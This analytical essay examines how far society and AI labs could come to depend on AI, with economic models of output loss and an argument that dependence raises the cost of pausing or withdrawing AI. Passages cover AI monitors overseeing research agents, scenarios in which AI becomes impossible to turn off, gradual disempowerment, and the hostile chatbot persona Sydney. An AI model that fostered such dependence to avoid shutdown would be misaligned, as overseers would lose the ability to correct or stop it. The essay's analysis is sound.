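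Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026. The figure uses the research organisation Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines AL3 as AI that collaborates and can do large portions of a task under close human direction, and AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", as AI that can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

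OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September, when *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that "according to our measurements" the company had an automated research intern. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide what to release. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, a more independent system, by March 2028.

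Both companies are evaluating their own work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic drew its figure from Slack messages and other internal records, and it acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. A model might overrate tasks that another copy of it performed. The companies also gain from looking advanced, and a striking figure supports Anthropic's argument for slower development. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let outside evaluators monitor such measures from within the company, which would help a good deal.

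OpenAI says it has an automated research "intern", but its own data are less impressive than that word suggests. KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé* reports that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning. By mid-August, the research staff logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work, but that figure adds up the time of agents running side by side, and an agent may achieve much less in a day than a researcher. Experiments per researcher also reached a record that month, partly because more computing power was available. KultureGeek notes that these figures measure activity, not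 discoveries.

The best check on the 26 per cent is how much faster the research goes. In its August 2026 risk report Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The two figures are compatible. If a share *f* of the work goes *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole goes

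1/(1 − f + f/s)

times as fast, a result known as Amdahl's law. Suppose the work that Claude leads once took 26 per cent of everyone's time and now takes none. The whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. If another 64 per cent also went one and a half times as fast, the total would still be only 1.9. The slowest remaining step sets the limit, and at Anthropic, The Next Web reports, that step is now people reviewing code.

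Even the estimate of "not twice as fast" is uncertain. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, warned that surveys of this kind seldom give well-calibrated answers. METR also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

If Anthropic is right, losing AI would slow its research by less than half, plus any shortfall from code that nobody has read. Its researchers led nearly all of the work themselves as recently as February, so most could probably do so again. AI products already in use would keep working. A halt to research usually does harm slowly, because it deprives people only of things they don't yet have. The harm comes faster where people need a constant supply of new technology to avoid falling behind. Security teams, for instance, have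 to repair new weaknesses before attackers exploit them. If attackers kept their AI and defenders lost theirs, a month without new repairs could do serious damage.

### What AGI would change about fallbacks

People are slow and expensive, but in most of these cases they can do the work as a last resort. If AGI only matched human ability, somebody could in principle still do each task. But employers would have a reason to stop training people for almost any intellectual job, so eventually there could be no one trained to take over.

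People may also be unable to take over from AI because there is too much work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that in one future Anthropic describes, a company of 100 people with AI does the work of 10,000 or more. If that company lost its AI, its staff could do at most 1 per cent of the work, however skilled they were. Anthropic already has a similar problem. Mint reports that the company's automated monitors checked more than a billion decisions by research and engineering agents in August 2026. A person who checked one every ten seconds, eight hours a day for 20 days, would get through 57,600, so Anthropic would need over 17,000 people to replace the monitors. If it lost them, in practice it would have to stop the agents or let them run unchecked.

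When AI does work that no person can do, people can't take over if it fails. Shehu's laboratory uses AI to find patterns in biological data that no human could feasibly spot, and has trouble understanding why the AI is wrong when it makes mistakes. Training more biologists wouldn't help. Such use becomes dependence when something else relies on the results. Until then it need not be, because nobody found those patterns until recently and people managed without them. If a hospital treatment used AI to reset the dose every minute from hundreds of measurements, for example, no doctor could take over. Patients would be safe only if the hospital had kept an older treatment and staff who knew how to give it. The substitute for AI in such cases is therefore usually a different, less ambitious way of meeting the same need, which somebody has to keep available.

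Generality adds a further risk, because one system could fill all five roles. Suppose five separate systems each fail 1 per cent of the time, independently. At least one is down for 4.9 per cent of the year, or about 430 hours, but all five are down together for only a tiny fraction of a second. If one equally reliable general system does all five jobs, they all stop together for about 88 hours a year. A firm that needs all five jobs done at once would still prefer the single system, because it would lose 88 hours rather than 430.

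The roles back each other up. When an email program fails, programmers repair it, and when the benefits office loses its decision system, it can bring in extra staff. But if the programmers and the extra staff are the same AI that has just failed, neither backup is available, much as a power station can't restart after a blackout if its pumps need electricity from the grid. People would have to restore the AI first, so they would need to keep at least that skill.

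Having several AGIs from different companies would reduce this danger, provided that they didn't share data centres and had enough spare capacity to serve one another's users. Any of them could take over all five roles with little rebuilding, which a specialised system could not do. An AGI could also reduce the need for itself. If asked to do data entry, for example, it could instead write an ordinary program to read the forms, along with a manual, and the customer could keep using both without the AGI, although its owner would then earn less from that customer.

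### Whether AI is already infrastructure

Some writers think the important change has already begun, regardless of what AI can do so far. Shehu suspects that people will recognise AGI only in retrospect. On this view, it will arrive through the "cumulative handover of decision-making authority" to systems whose reasoning people can no longer trace, check or override. No single system would need to achieve general intelligence. The handover goes unnoticed because each step is small and infrastructure becomes invisible when it works. Institutions also fall behind. AI products change within weeks, while a university takes years to revise a curriculum, so it ends up recording the AI it has already deployed instead of choosing what to deploy.

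Shehu uses the word AGI in an unusual way, to mean a condition of society rather than a level of capability. Fairly weak AI could bring about this condition if enough people stopped checking the AI. That is a reasonable worry, but it differs from AI being foundational. A university might have no idea why its AI ranks applicants as it does, and still be able to switch it off and read the applications. A city can't do without its water pumps, even if engineers understand every part of them.

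Shehu says the change has happened when "model failure feels like infrastructure failure". People were upset when an update broke the way they wrote or did research, because they had lost something they used every day. Their reaction is weak evidence, because the South Koreans who went without chatbots for four days were also frustrated, yet all of them managed. A better sign would be how long people took to resume their work and what they lost in the meantime.

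The argument is stronger on how fallbacks disappear. If nobody can reconstruct why a system decides as it does, nobody can write the rule a person should follow without it. Staff in the benefits office could then have to invent a new policy during a crisis, instead of slowly returning to manual decisions. Shehu's evidence for how far this has gone comes mostly from experience at one university, and the essay gives no count of decisions that people can no longer make.

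Mushkani and colleagues make a more definite claim, that AI arguably already meets the conditions for societal infrastructure. They conclude that the people AI affects have a "Right to AI", a say in its goals, its data and the risks it may take, through bodies such as local AI councils. This goes beyond a right to have a decision explained. They model it on the philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city", the idea that residents should shape a city rather than leave it to planners.

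Their evidence that AI is widely adopted and influences people's lives doesn't show that people depend on it. Someone claiming benefits can't do without the benefits office, but depends on AI only if the office can no longer decide claims another way. Their remaining condition, a need for collective management, is about how something should be run, not whether people could manage without it. A public park, for example, may need collective management, but a city can still close it for a month.

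This argument doesn't establish that AI is foundational, but people might reasonably want a say while institutions can still choose which fallbacks to keep.

Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, comes closer to a test of dependence. Drawing on Star and Ruhleder's work, Herrera calls something infrastructural when others organise their work around it, people need access to it to take part, and replacing it would cause significant disruption. A benefits office that had dismissed its officers would meet all three conditions. An office that still had them, and rehearsed with them, might meet only the first two. Herrera doesn't try to count how many important activities meet all three, because the paper sets out concepts for later research to test.

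## How much could come to rest on AI

Nobody has counted the important activities that would stop without AI. Total spending on AI would be much easier to calculate, but it could understate how much depends on AI, because people often pay very little for things they could hardly do without.

### Why spending is a poor guide to dependence

A bakery spends far more on flour than on water. With 1 per cent less water, the staff might rinse the trays less thoroughly, but with 90 per cent less they could hardly make bread. The water bill is a good guide to what a little more or less water is worth to the bakery, but it greatly understates the harm of losing most of it.

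The economist Charles Hulten gave a precise version of the first half of this point in 1978. Under Hulten's theorem, a small change in one industry's productivity has this effect on gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces:

percentage change in GDP = (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × percentage change in industry's productivity

If an industry's sales equal 2 per cent of GDP and it becomes 1 per cent less productive, GDP falls by 0.02 per cent, whether the industry sells electricity or greetings cards. The theorem assumes an efficient economy, in which buyers keep buying each product until one more unit is worth only its price. The first units may have been worth far more.

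That is why the theorem is reliable only for small changes. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends it to large ones. The effect of a large change also depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one, which industries buy from which, and how costs change with the scale of production. Baqaee and Farhi found that allowing for such effects almost triples the estimated impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, adds that rapid rises in the oil price came before almost all American recessions, although the oil industry is too small for Hulten's theorem to explain this. The timing doesn't prove that oil caused those recessions, but it fits the idea that disruption to a small industry can do a lot of economic damage.

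### How an input with 2 per cent of spending could cost most of output

Suppose AI accounts for 2 per cent of what an economy spends on production, and people, buildings and everything else account for the other 98. How far output falls when AI becomes scarce depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The other inputs can replace AI fairly easily if the elasticity is above 1, poorly if it is below 1, and not at all if it is zero, just as extra bicycle frames can't make up for missing wheels.

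Let *x* be the amount of AI available compared with today, *s* its share of spending today (0.02), and σ the elasticity. If the amount of everything else stays the same, output compared with today is

Y = [sx^ρ + (1 − s)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes Y = x^s. After a 90 per cent cut in AI, *x* is 0.1, so at an elasticity of 1 output is 0.1^0.02 = 0.955, a fall of about 4.5 per cent. At an elasticity of 0.25, ρ is −3 and output is

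Y = [0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98]^(−1/3) = 0.36

which is a fall of about 64 per cent. The same formula gives these changes in output:

| AI available | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% less | −0.02% | −0.02% | −0.02% | −0.02% |
| 50% less | −1.2% | −1.4% | −2.0% | −4.3% |
| 90% less | −2.7% | −4.5% | −15% | −64% |
| Ten times as much | +8.8% | +4.7% | +1.8% | +0.7% |

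For a 1 per cent cut in the supply of AI, the result matches Hulten's theorem at every elasticity. An economist who saw only small changes in supply therefore could not tell whether a large cut would barely reduce output or eliminate most of it.

As the elasticity falls, losing AI reduces output more, but adding AI raises it less. At 0.25, a tenfold increase in AI adds only 0.7 per cent to output, and even an unlimited supply would add hardly any more, because the other inputs would limit production. Losing AI could therefore greatly reduce output even if AI adds little to growth, so a forecast of modest growth doesn't mean that dependence will be low.

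AI's share of spending would also change with its supply. If buyers paid what the last unit was worth to them, then at an elasticity of 0.25 a 90 per cent cut in supply would raise AI's share from 2 to about 95 per cent of spending, while a tenfold increase in supply would reduce it to 0.002 per cent. As AI becomes cheaper and more plentiful, it could therefore become a tiny part of spending even for firms that still can't work without it.

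The example exaggerates the loss because its formula doesn't allow for a return to working without AI. At any elasticity of 1 or less, output falls to zero if AI disappears completely, which can't be right for an economy that managed without AI a few years ago. If the invented office that went from 100 units to 130 with AI could return fully to its old methods, it would lose 23 per cent of its output, whatever the elasticity. If it had lost some of the means to work without AI and fell to 85 units, it would lose 35 per cent.

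The elasticity also changes over time. It is usually lower in the first week of a shortage than a year later, when people have had time to find other ways of working. It can also fall over decades as people rebuild around a technology, the way American factories did when they took out their engines and shafts.

### Why far more code led to only a little more software

For software, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The study followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026, using public records and Microsoft's internal data on AI tool use. It compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI at the time might have been using it privately.

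The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take a whole task and return with the result. Developers who used all three made 180 per cent more commits. But the gains shrank at each stage between writing code and releasing a program:

| Stage | Output with all three generations of tools, compared with none |
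|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. At each stage, somebody has to add further effort to the output of the stage before, for example by reviewing changes or preparing a release. Their equation for a single stage has the same form as the one above, except that *s* stands for how heavily the stage relies on the output of the one before. If it relies equally on that output and on human effort, even an unlimited supply of code raises its own output by at most

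0.5^(−1/3) − 1 = 26 per cent

A tool that helps a little at a late stage can therefore add more to the final output than a much more impressive tool that only writes code.

The gains shrank again once programs reached the public. Across four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. A larger share of them did not attract even a modest audience. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

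Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the study is not an experiment, although adopters and their matches followed similar trends before adoption. The bottleneck explanation is also less certain than the pattern. AI may use more lines than a person would to do the same job, and developers may not yet have released some projects they started with it. Either would make the gains in releases smaller than the gains in code, even if human effort were not a bottleneck.

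This estimate of 0.25 describes how well extra code makes up for a shortage of human effort at later stages, and it comes from adding AI rather than removing it. So it would be wrong to put it into the earlier example and conclude that the economy would lose 64 per cent of its output without most of its AI. In the model, a developer who loses AI can write the code by hand. Releases would then fall from 1.3 times the old level to the old level, a loss of 23 per cent, provided developers could still work as they used to.

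Software is also the most advanced use of generative AI, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply elsewhere. Even within software, they could not observe most of the programs companies write for their own use. A home for the elderly might find AI much easier to replace than a software firm would, because most of the home's work is physical.

Averaging elasticities from different industries would also give the wrong answer. Suppose a tenth of the economy has an elasticity of 0.25 and the rest has an elasticity of 2, AI is 2 per cent of spending in both parts, and neither part buys from the other. A 90 per cent cut in AI then lowers total output by about 8.8 per cent, but using the average elasticity, about 1.8, would give a loss of only 2.8 per cent. Most of the loss comes from the small part that can't adapt, and it would be greater if the rest of the economy needed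 that part's products.

### Rival forecasts and what they assume

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ widely. Estimates of the rise in total factor productivity (output relative to the capital and labour used) range from below 1 per cent to 35 per cent over a decade, according to *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, an International Monetary Fund staff paper by Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026).

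Most estimates multiply the share of tasks that AI can help with by the average gain on each. Published figures run from 23 to 80 per cent for the share and from 15 to 55 per cent for the gain. Multiplying the two low figures gives about 3 per cent and multiplying the two high ones gives 44 per cent, because disagreements about the share and the gain compound.

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 put the rise at no more than about 0.7 per cent over ten years. He assumed that firms would find AI profitable for only about 5 per cent of the economy's tasks in that time, and that it would lower the cost of those tasks by about 14 per cent. Hulten's theorem then gives

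0.05 × 0.14 = 0.007

The savings came from early experiments with AI, and later tools can do much more. Bellon and colleagues also argue that current estimates could be too low because AI may speed up invention itself, which calculations based on existing tasks leave out. These are good reasons to expect more than 0.7 per cent. But the software study supports Acemoglu's caution, since very large gains on one task led to much smaller gains in finished products.

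The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect slow change, for a different reason. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and getting those products adopted across society. They argue that adoption moves at the speed of people and institutions, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and so may take decades. They count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. AI could still become foundational under their forecast, but people would have much longer to decide which fallbacks to keep.

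*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a much faster path. AI first takes over programming and then AI research, so each generation of AI helps to build the next one sooner. Companies and governments racing against rivals then give it more and more responsibility. This path requires AI research to avoid the kind of bottleneck that limited software releases. Otherwise, by Amdahl's law, scarce computers or the need for human judgement could limit the speed of the whole process. If AI can ease those limits too, slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would do little to delay AI research.

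In *Russell's Teapot*, Storm (2026), an economist at Delft University of Technology, predicts that the boom can't last. He points to cash shortages at AI companies, a growing price war, trouble among private lenders, and higher energy costs and interest rates. Storm expects productivity to disappoint even without those problems, because people have to supervise AI and correct its mistakes. About 80 per cent of the 6,000 firms in the four-country survey described earlier reported no measurable effect from AI on employment or productivity over three years.

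The financial part of this argument is stronger than the technical part. Storm wrote in April 2026 and relied partly on tests of models that newer ones have since overtaken. Token prices could be falling because of a price war, but also because AI has become cheaper to run. And a firm can depend on AI without becoming much more productive, as in the earlier example of the three offices. Storm's warnings about brittle code in critical systems describe a similar case, in which the benefit is small and the possible loss is large.

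A crash could also hurt people who never use AI. According to Storm, AI-related companies drove nearly 80 per cent of the 2025 gains in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. The research firm Gartner forecast worldwide AI spending of $2.5 trillion in 2026, roughly 2 per cent of world output. Much of that money pays for building data centres rather than using AI, so an economy can depend on investment in AI before it depends on using it. If construction stopped, builders and suppliers would lose work even if offices could manage without AI.

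### The British government's scenarios for 2030

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes five possible futures against which officials can test their plans, rather than trying to say which forecast is right. Experts helped choose six critical uncertainties, which GO-Science scored from 1 to 5 in each future. Depending on the uncertainty, a high score means very capable AI, many competing suppliers (distribution), AI that stays under control (security), deep and autonomous use (adoption), AI that mostly replaces workers (displacement), or close cooperation between countries.

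| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A score of 1 for capability or adoption is low only by the standards of 2030. In Slow Burn, the most cautious of the five futures, progress slows after 2028 and AI adds little to economic growth, but AI still writes nearly all code. Software maintenance could therefore depend heavily on AI even in that future.

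Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, so comparing them shows what else affects dependence. In Augmented Growth, most firms keep their staff and use AI to produce more, and several American companies supply the leading systems. In Transformation Economy, large firms operate with very few people, only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs, and most users rely on two American companies.

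If AI failed in Transformation Economy, few people would be left to take over, and another supplier would be unlikely to have enough capacity. Open-weight models lag about 18 months behind the leading model. With that lag, if time horizons doubled every seven months, the best open-weight model's horizon would be about a sixth of the leader's.

Adoption largely determines how many activities a failure would interrupt, while displacement and distribution determine who or what could take over those activities. Security and cooperation matter more for how likely a failure is, since a fault, an attack or a government's decision could cut off the supply of AI. Capability matters mostly because it affects the other factors. GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI will be adopted more widely, but acknowledges that law, culture or limited access could keep adoption low.

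But keeping people in work doesn't remove the risk. In Augmented Growth, unemployment is stable, but many workers' skills have declined, and they "depend entirely on AI to perform their roles effectively and struggle when systems fail". The displacement score is a poor measure of this dependence because it covers whether people still have jobs, not whether they can do them unaided. None of the six uncertainties covers whether organisations keep a tested fallback, though this could determine how much harm a failure does. Two versions of Augmented Growth could have identical scores, yet a failure could do much more harm in one of them if only the other's hospitals had rehearsed working without AI.

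GO-Science gives no probabilities for the scenarios. It leaves out British government action so that departments can test their own policies in them. The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the three scenarios with the most capable AI. It assumed AI would be advanced and considered whether adopting it would build up Britain's own abilities or tie the health service to particular platforms. Britain buys most of its AI from abroad, and Bellon and colleagues conclude from a model of the British economy that even moderate disruption to foreign AI models could cause large losses of output.

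### What surveys of experts add

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives probabilities for AI progress by 2030. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the institute and its partners surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. On average, the economists gave a 47 per cent chance to moderate progress, in which AI can do five-day coding tasks and run partly independent laboratories. They gave a 14 per cent chance to rapid progress, in which AI outperforms all software engineers and can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive.

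Even so, the median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by only about 2.5 per cent a year. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, government agencies and private forecasters typically predict 2.0 per cent for the medium run and 1.7 per cent for the long run. Economists explained that new technologies take decades to bring economic gains, that human labour would remain a bottleneck, and that power stations and data centres take years to build.

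If progress were rapid, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 per cent a year, which would make the economy a quarter larger by 2050 than in the main forecast. But the economists were very unsure, and their 80 per cent range for growth in 2050 ran from 1 to 7 per cent. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6 per cent in 2025 to 55 per cent in 2050, with AI responsible for about half the decline. The labour force forecast is more relevant to dependence than the growth figures, because people who leave a trade are no longer available to take over from AI.

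The sample covered economists who study AI or technological change and prominent economists from other fields, and the researchers adjusted the results for differences between those who replied and those who didn't. But the group was small, at 69 people, and the survey closed before many of the more capable models of 2026 came out. Its questions covered growth and employment but not what would happen if AI failed, so a respondent who expected 2.5 per cent growth could also expect an outage to be very costly.

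Elon University in North Carolina asked technology experts more directly about AI's influence, and 386 answered at least one question (Anderson and Rainie, 2026, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*). Of those who answered the question, 82 per cent expected AI to have a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years, and 56 per cent thought that when this happened, AI would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions.

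These percentages deserve much less weight than the economists' forecasts. The researchers invited more than 4,000 people, but fewer than one in ten took part, and only about 330 to 360 answered each question. The sample was not chosen at random, and the experts who replied may have been the ones most worried or most excited about AI.

The wording also combines very different roles. A respondent could give the same answer about a route planner, which influences a delivery driver who could manage with a map, and an automatic train, which controls its route and may have no driver. Forty-five per cent expected most people to be only a little or not at all resilient, but that question was about adjusting to AI, not coping without it. The canvass is useful mainly for the worries the experts describe in their essays, such as deferring to AI and losing the ability to make independent judgements.

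### Observations that would favour each forecast

Some of these forecasts will be easier to tell apart within a few years. The most useful evidence would be an outcome that is likely under one forecast and unlikely under the others.

| Forecast | What would favour it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor's slow spread | AI keeps improving, but use in core work grows slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous | Hospitals, courts and banks let AI make most of their decisions within a few years |
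| Acemoglu's modest productivity gain | AI remains profitable for few tasks, and national productivity growth hardly changes | Productivity rises well above trend in the industries that use AI most |
| Storm's end of the boom | AI companies fail or cut capacity because customers won't pay what the service costs | AI companies cover their full costs from customers while use keeps growing |
| The AI Futures Project's fast path | AI research speeds up several times over, and each new system shortens the work on the next | AI does most of the research work, but progress barely speeds up |

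A single observation can still mislead. National productivity could jump because the economy is recovering from a recession, and an AI company could fail because it was badly run. More than one of the forecasts could also come true. People could keep using AI after a financial crash, just as they kept using the internet after the dot-com crash of 2000. AI research could speed up for years before hospitals changed how they work.

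None of these observations would measure dependence directly. To do so, economists would need to compare what an industry pays for AI with what it loses when most of its AI fails. A short outage, or the failure of a single supplier, would not be enough for this comparison. Even a rough measurement would be useful, because it could distinguish a loss of 4.5 per cent of output from a loss of 64 per cent.

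## What dependence does to the ability to pause or withdraw AI

Dependence can make stopping AI too damaging to attempt, even when a minister has the legal power to order it and engineers know exactly which computers to stop. A country that would lose 4.5 per cent of its output without most of its AI could switch it off in an emergency and get through a difficult month, but one that would lose 64 per cent might not dare to.

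People might want to stop AI that is working well for its users, for example because it has started breaking into other companies' computers. They could pause it temporarily or withdraw it from use altogether. An outage happens whether or not anyone is ready for it, but somebody has to decide on a withdrawal and will take the blame for the damage it does.

### Early warnings

In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation. They need respirators to visit the surface, but visiting has come to seem vulgar, so the authorities abolish respirators and hardly anyone objects. Each engineer knows one part of the Machine and nobody understands the whole. When the music develops a fault, people complain and then get used to it. When their beds stop appearing, the committee responsible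 for repairs admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. The Machine finally fails, and people crowd into the tunnels, some screaming for respirators.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the Machine fails without anyone deciding to withdraw it. But people had already lost that choice when they gave up the respirators that let them go outside, a loss that hardly affected them at the time.

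The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines can act faster than people can understand what they are doing, so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He imagined a bottle factory programmed to produce as much as possible. Its owner could go bankrupt, surrounded by bottles nobody wants, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This problem can arise without any dependence, since the owner could have stopped production cheaply on any day if he had known he needed to. The two problems are worse together, because people who find out late have to stop with no time to prepare.

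The clearest early statement of the argument about dependence is a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy (2000) quotes it in *Why the future doesn't need us*, having found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kaczynski predicts that people will let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until the system is too complex for people to run and "turning them off would amount to suicide". In this account, nobody hands over power on purpose, and the machines don't seize it. Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

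People can rely on a machine's decisions for years and still have another way to decide. Turning the machines off becomes suicidal only if people also lose their fallbacks, which the passage takes for granted. The passage also treats turning off as a single act, though it can be done gradually. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* similarly predicts that people will end up with AI systems that "can no more be turned off than oil companies". Yet Britain ran on coal for well over a century and closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, even though closing them all in one week in 1960 would have been a catastrophe.

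### How dependence raises the bar for stopping

Suppose a government is considering a 30-day stop to a widely used AI system that may be about to cause serious harm. The stop would cost $2 billion a day in lost output, and recovering afterwards would cost another $20 billion. In billions of dollars, the total is

30 × 2 + 20 = 80

The stop is worthwhile only if it reduces expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) by more than $80 billion. If the feared disaster would cost $1 trillion, the stop has to lower its probability by more than 8 percentage points.

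Some years later, firms have dismissed staff and made new commitments, and the same stop would cost $20 billion a day:

30 × 20 + 20 = 620

The bar is now $620 billion, although the system is no safer than before.

| Cost per day | Cost of a 30-day stop | Required fall in the probability of a $1 trillion disaster | Required fall in the probability of a $500 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $80 billion | 8 points | 16 points |
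| $5 billion | $170 billion | 17 points | 34 points |
| $20 billion | $620 billion | 62 points | Impossible |

If stopping the system cost $20 billion a day, stopping it would be a mistake even to prevent a certain $500 billion disaster, because stopping would do more damage. A government that let the disaster happen would not be weak or careless. Dependence can make it reasonable to tolerate dangers that nobody would once have accepted.

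Dependence also delays action. Evidence of danger usually builds up slowly, from a worrying test to a small accident to a larger one. A government that needs an 8-point reduction in the risk of disaster to justify acting could act after the test. One that needs a 62-point reduction has to wait until disaster is more likely than not, and some of the harm may already have happened by then.

In practice the bar for ordering a stop may be even higher, because a minister who orders one will have to answer for $80 billion of visible losses, and if the stop works, nobody will see the disaster it prevented.

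### How people could lose the influence to order a stop

The government in this example counts everybody's losses and acts on the result. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that governments would keep doing this. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces their part in the economy, culture and the state. This could happen without any AI system disobeying its owner.

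Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument with two reasons why institutions serve people. People steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people to do its work.

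AI would remove the economy's need for people by doing their work. American workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people. If AI can do most jobs better and more cheaply, firms that keep human staff and decision-makers lose business to firms that don't. Wages then shrink as a share of income, and firms have less reason to make what ordinary people want. This shift can start before AI is good enough to do a job, because few people will spend years training for work they expect to disappear.

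Total output could grow quickly while people lose power. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people live comfortably on investments or state payments but decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities, perhaps because businesses run by AI outbid them for land and energy.

The state needs people as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials. If it could tax AI companies and use AI to keep order, it could ignore many of its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of powerful groups instead of answering to taxpayers.

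Beliefs that ruin the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities. AI systems that write, recommend and talk to each other could keep such beliefs going without healthy human believers. This is the most speculative part of the argument. One of its few concrete examples is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in a Microsoft chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney so much that it entered the training data of later models, some of which can easily imitate it. By the paper's own account, Sydney did little actual harm.

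Losses in one area can then make the others worse. Suppose wages collapse and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens depend on the government for money, and it no longer needs their taxes. The government also has a strong reason to protect the companies that supply its revenue. Those companies can spend money on persuading the public, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If people later wanted to withdraw AI, the government would have to give up its main source of revenue, and they would lose the incomes it pays for.

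### Objections and replies

The economist Tyler Cowen found the paper clever but unconvincing. One of his objections was that humans were never in control, since nobody directs the course of a whole civilisation. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that nobody was in charge, but replies that power has always required human cooperation, so systems that treated people badly enough eventually broke down. This is a good reply because the hypothesis is about people losing leverage and doesn't assume that anyone was in control. But Mowshowitz also says that many dictatorships have treated people terribly while needing their labour, so the protection people would lose is real but was never very strong.

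Cowen also thought AI systems were unlikely to collude against people, and expected rival systems and owners to keep each other in check. Mowshowitz replies that the argument requires only competition, not collusion, since an owner who lets AI act freely will beat one who stops to approve each decision. He adds that rivalry between AI systems wouldn't necessarily protect people, just as rivalry between people doesn't protect monkeys.

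This reply assumes that removing people from decisions is nearly always profitable. It often won't be where mistakes are expensive, as in the earlier example of the checked reports, and courts can make mistakes more expensive by holding owners responsible for them.

Two examples give some further reason to doubt the hypothesis. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are careful not to offend them. Norway has had large oil revenues for half a century and is still a democracy. Votes and laws can evidently protect people whom the economy doesn't need. A supporter of the hypothesis could answer that most workers expect to retire one day, and that Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still needs its workforce. Neither example settles the matter, because no country has yet been able to manage without most of its people.

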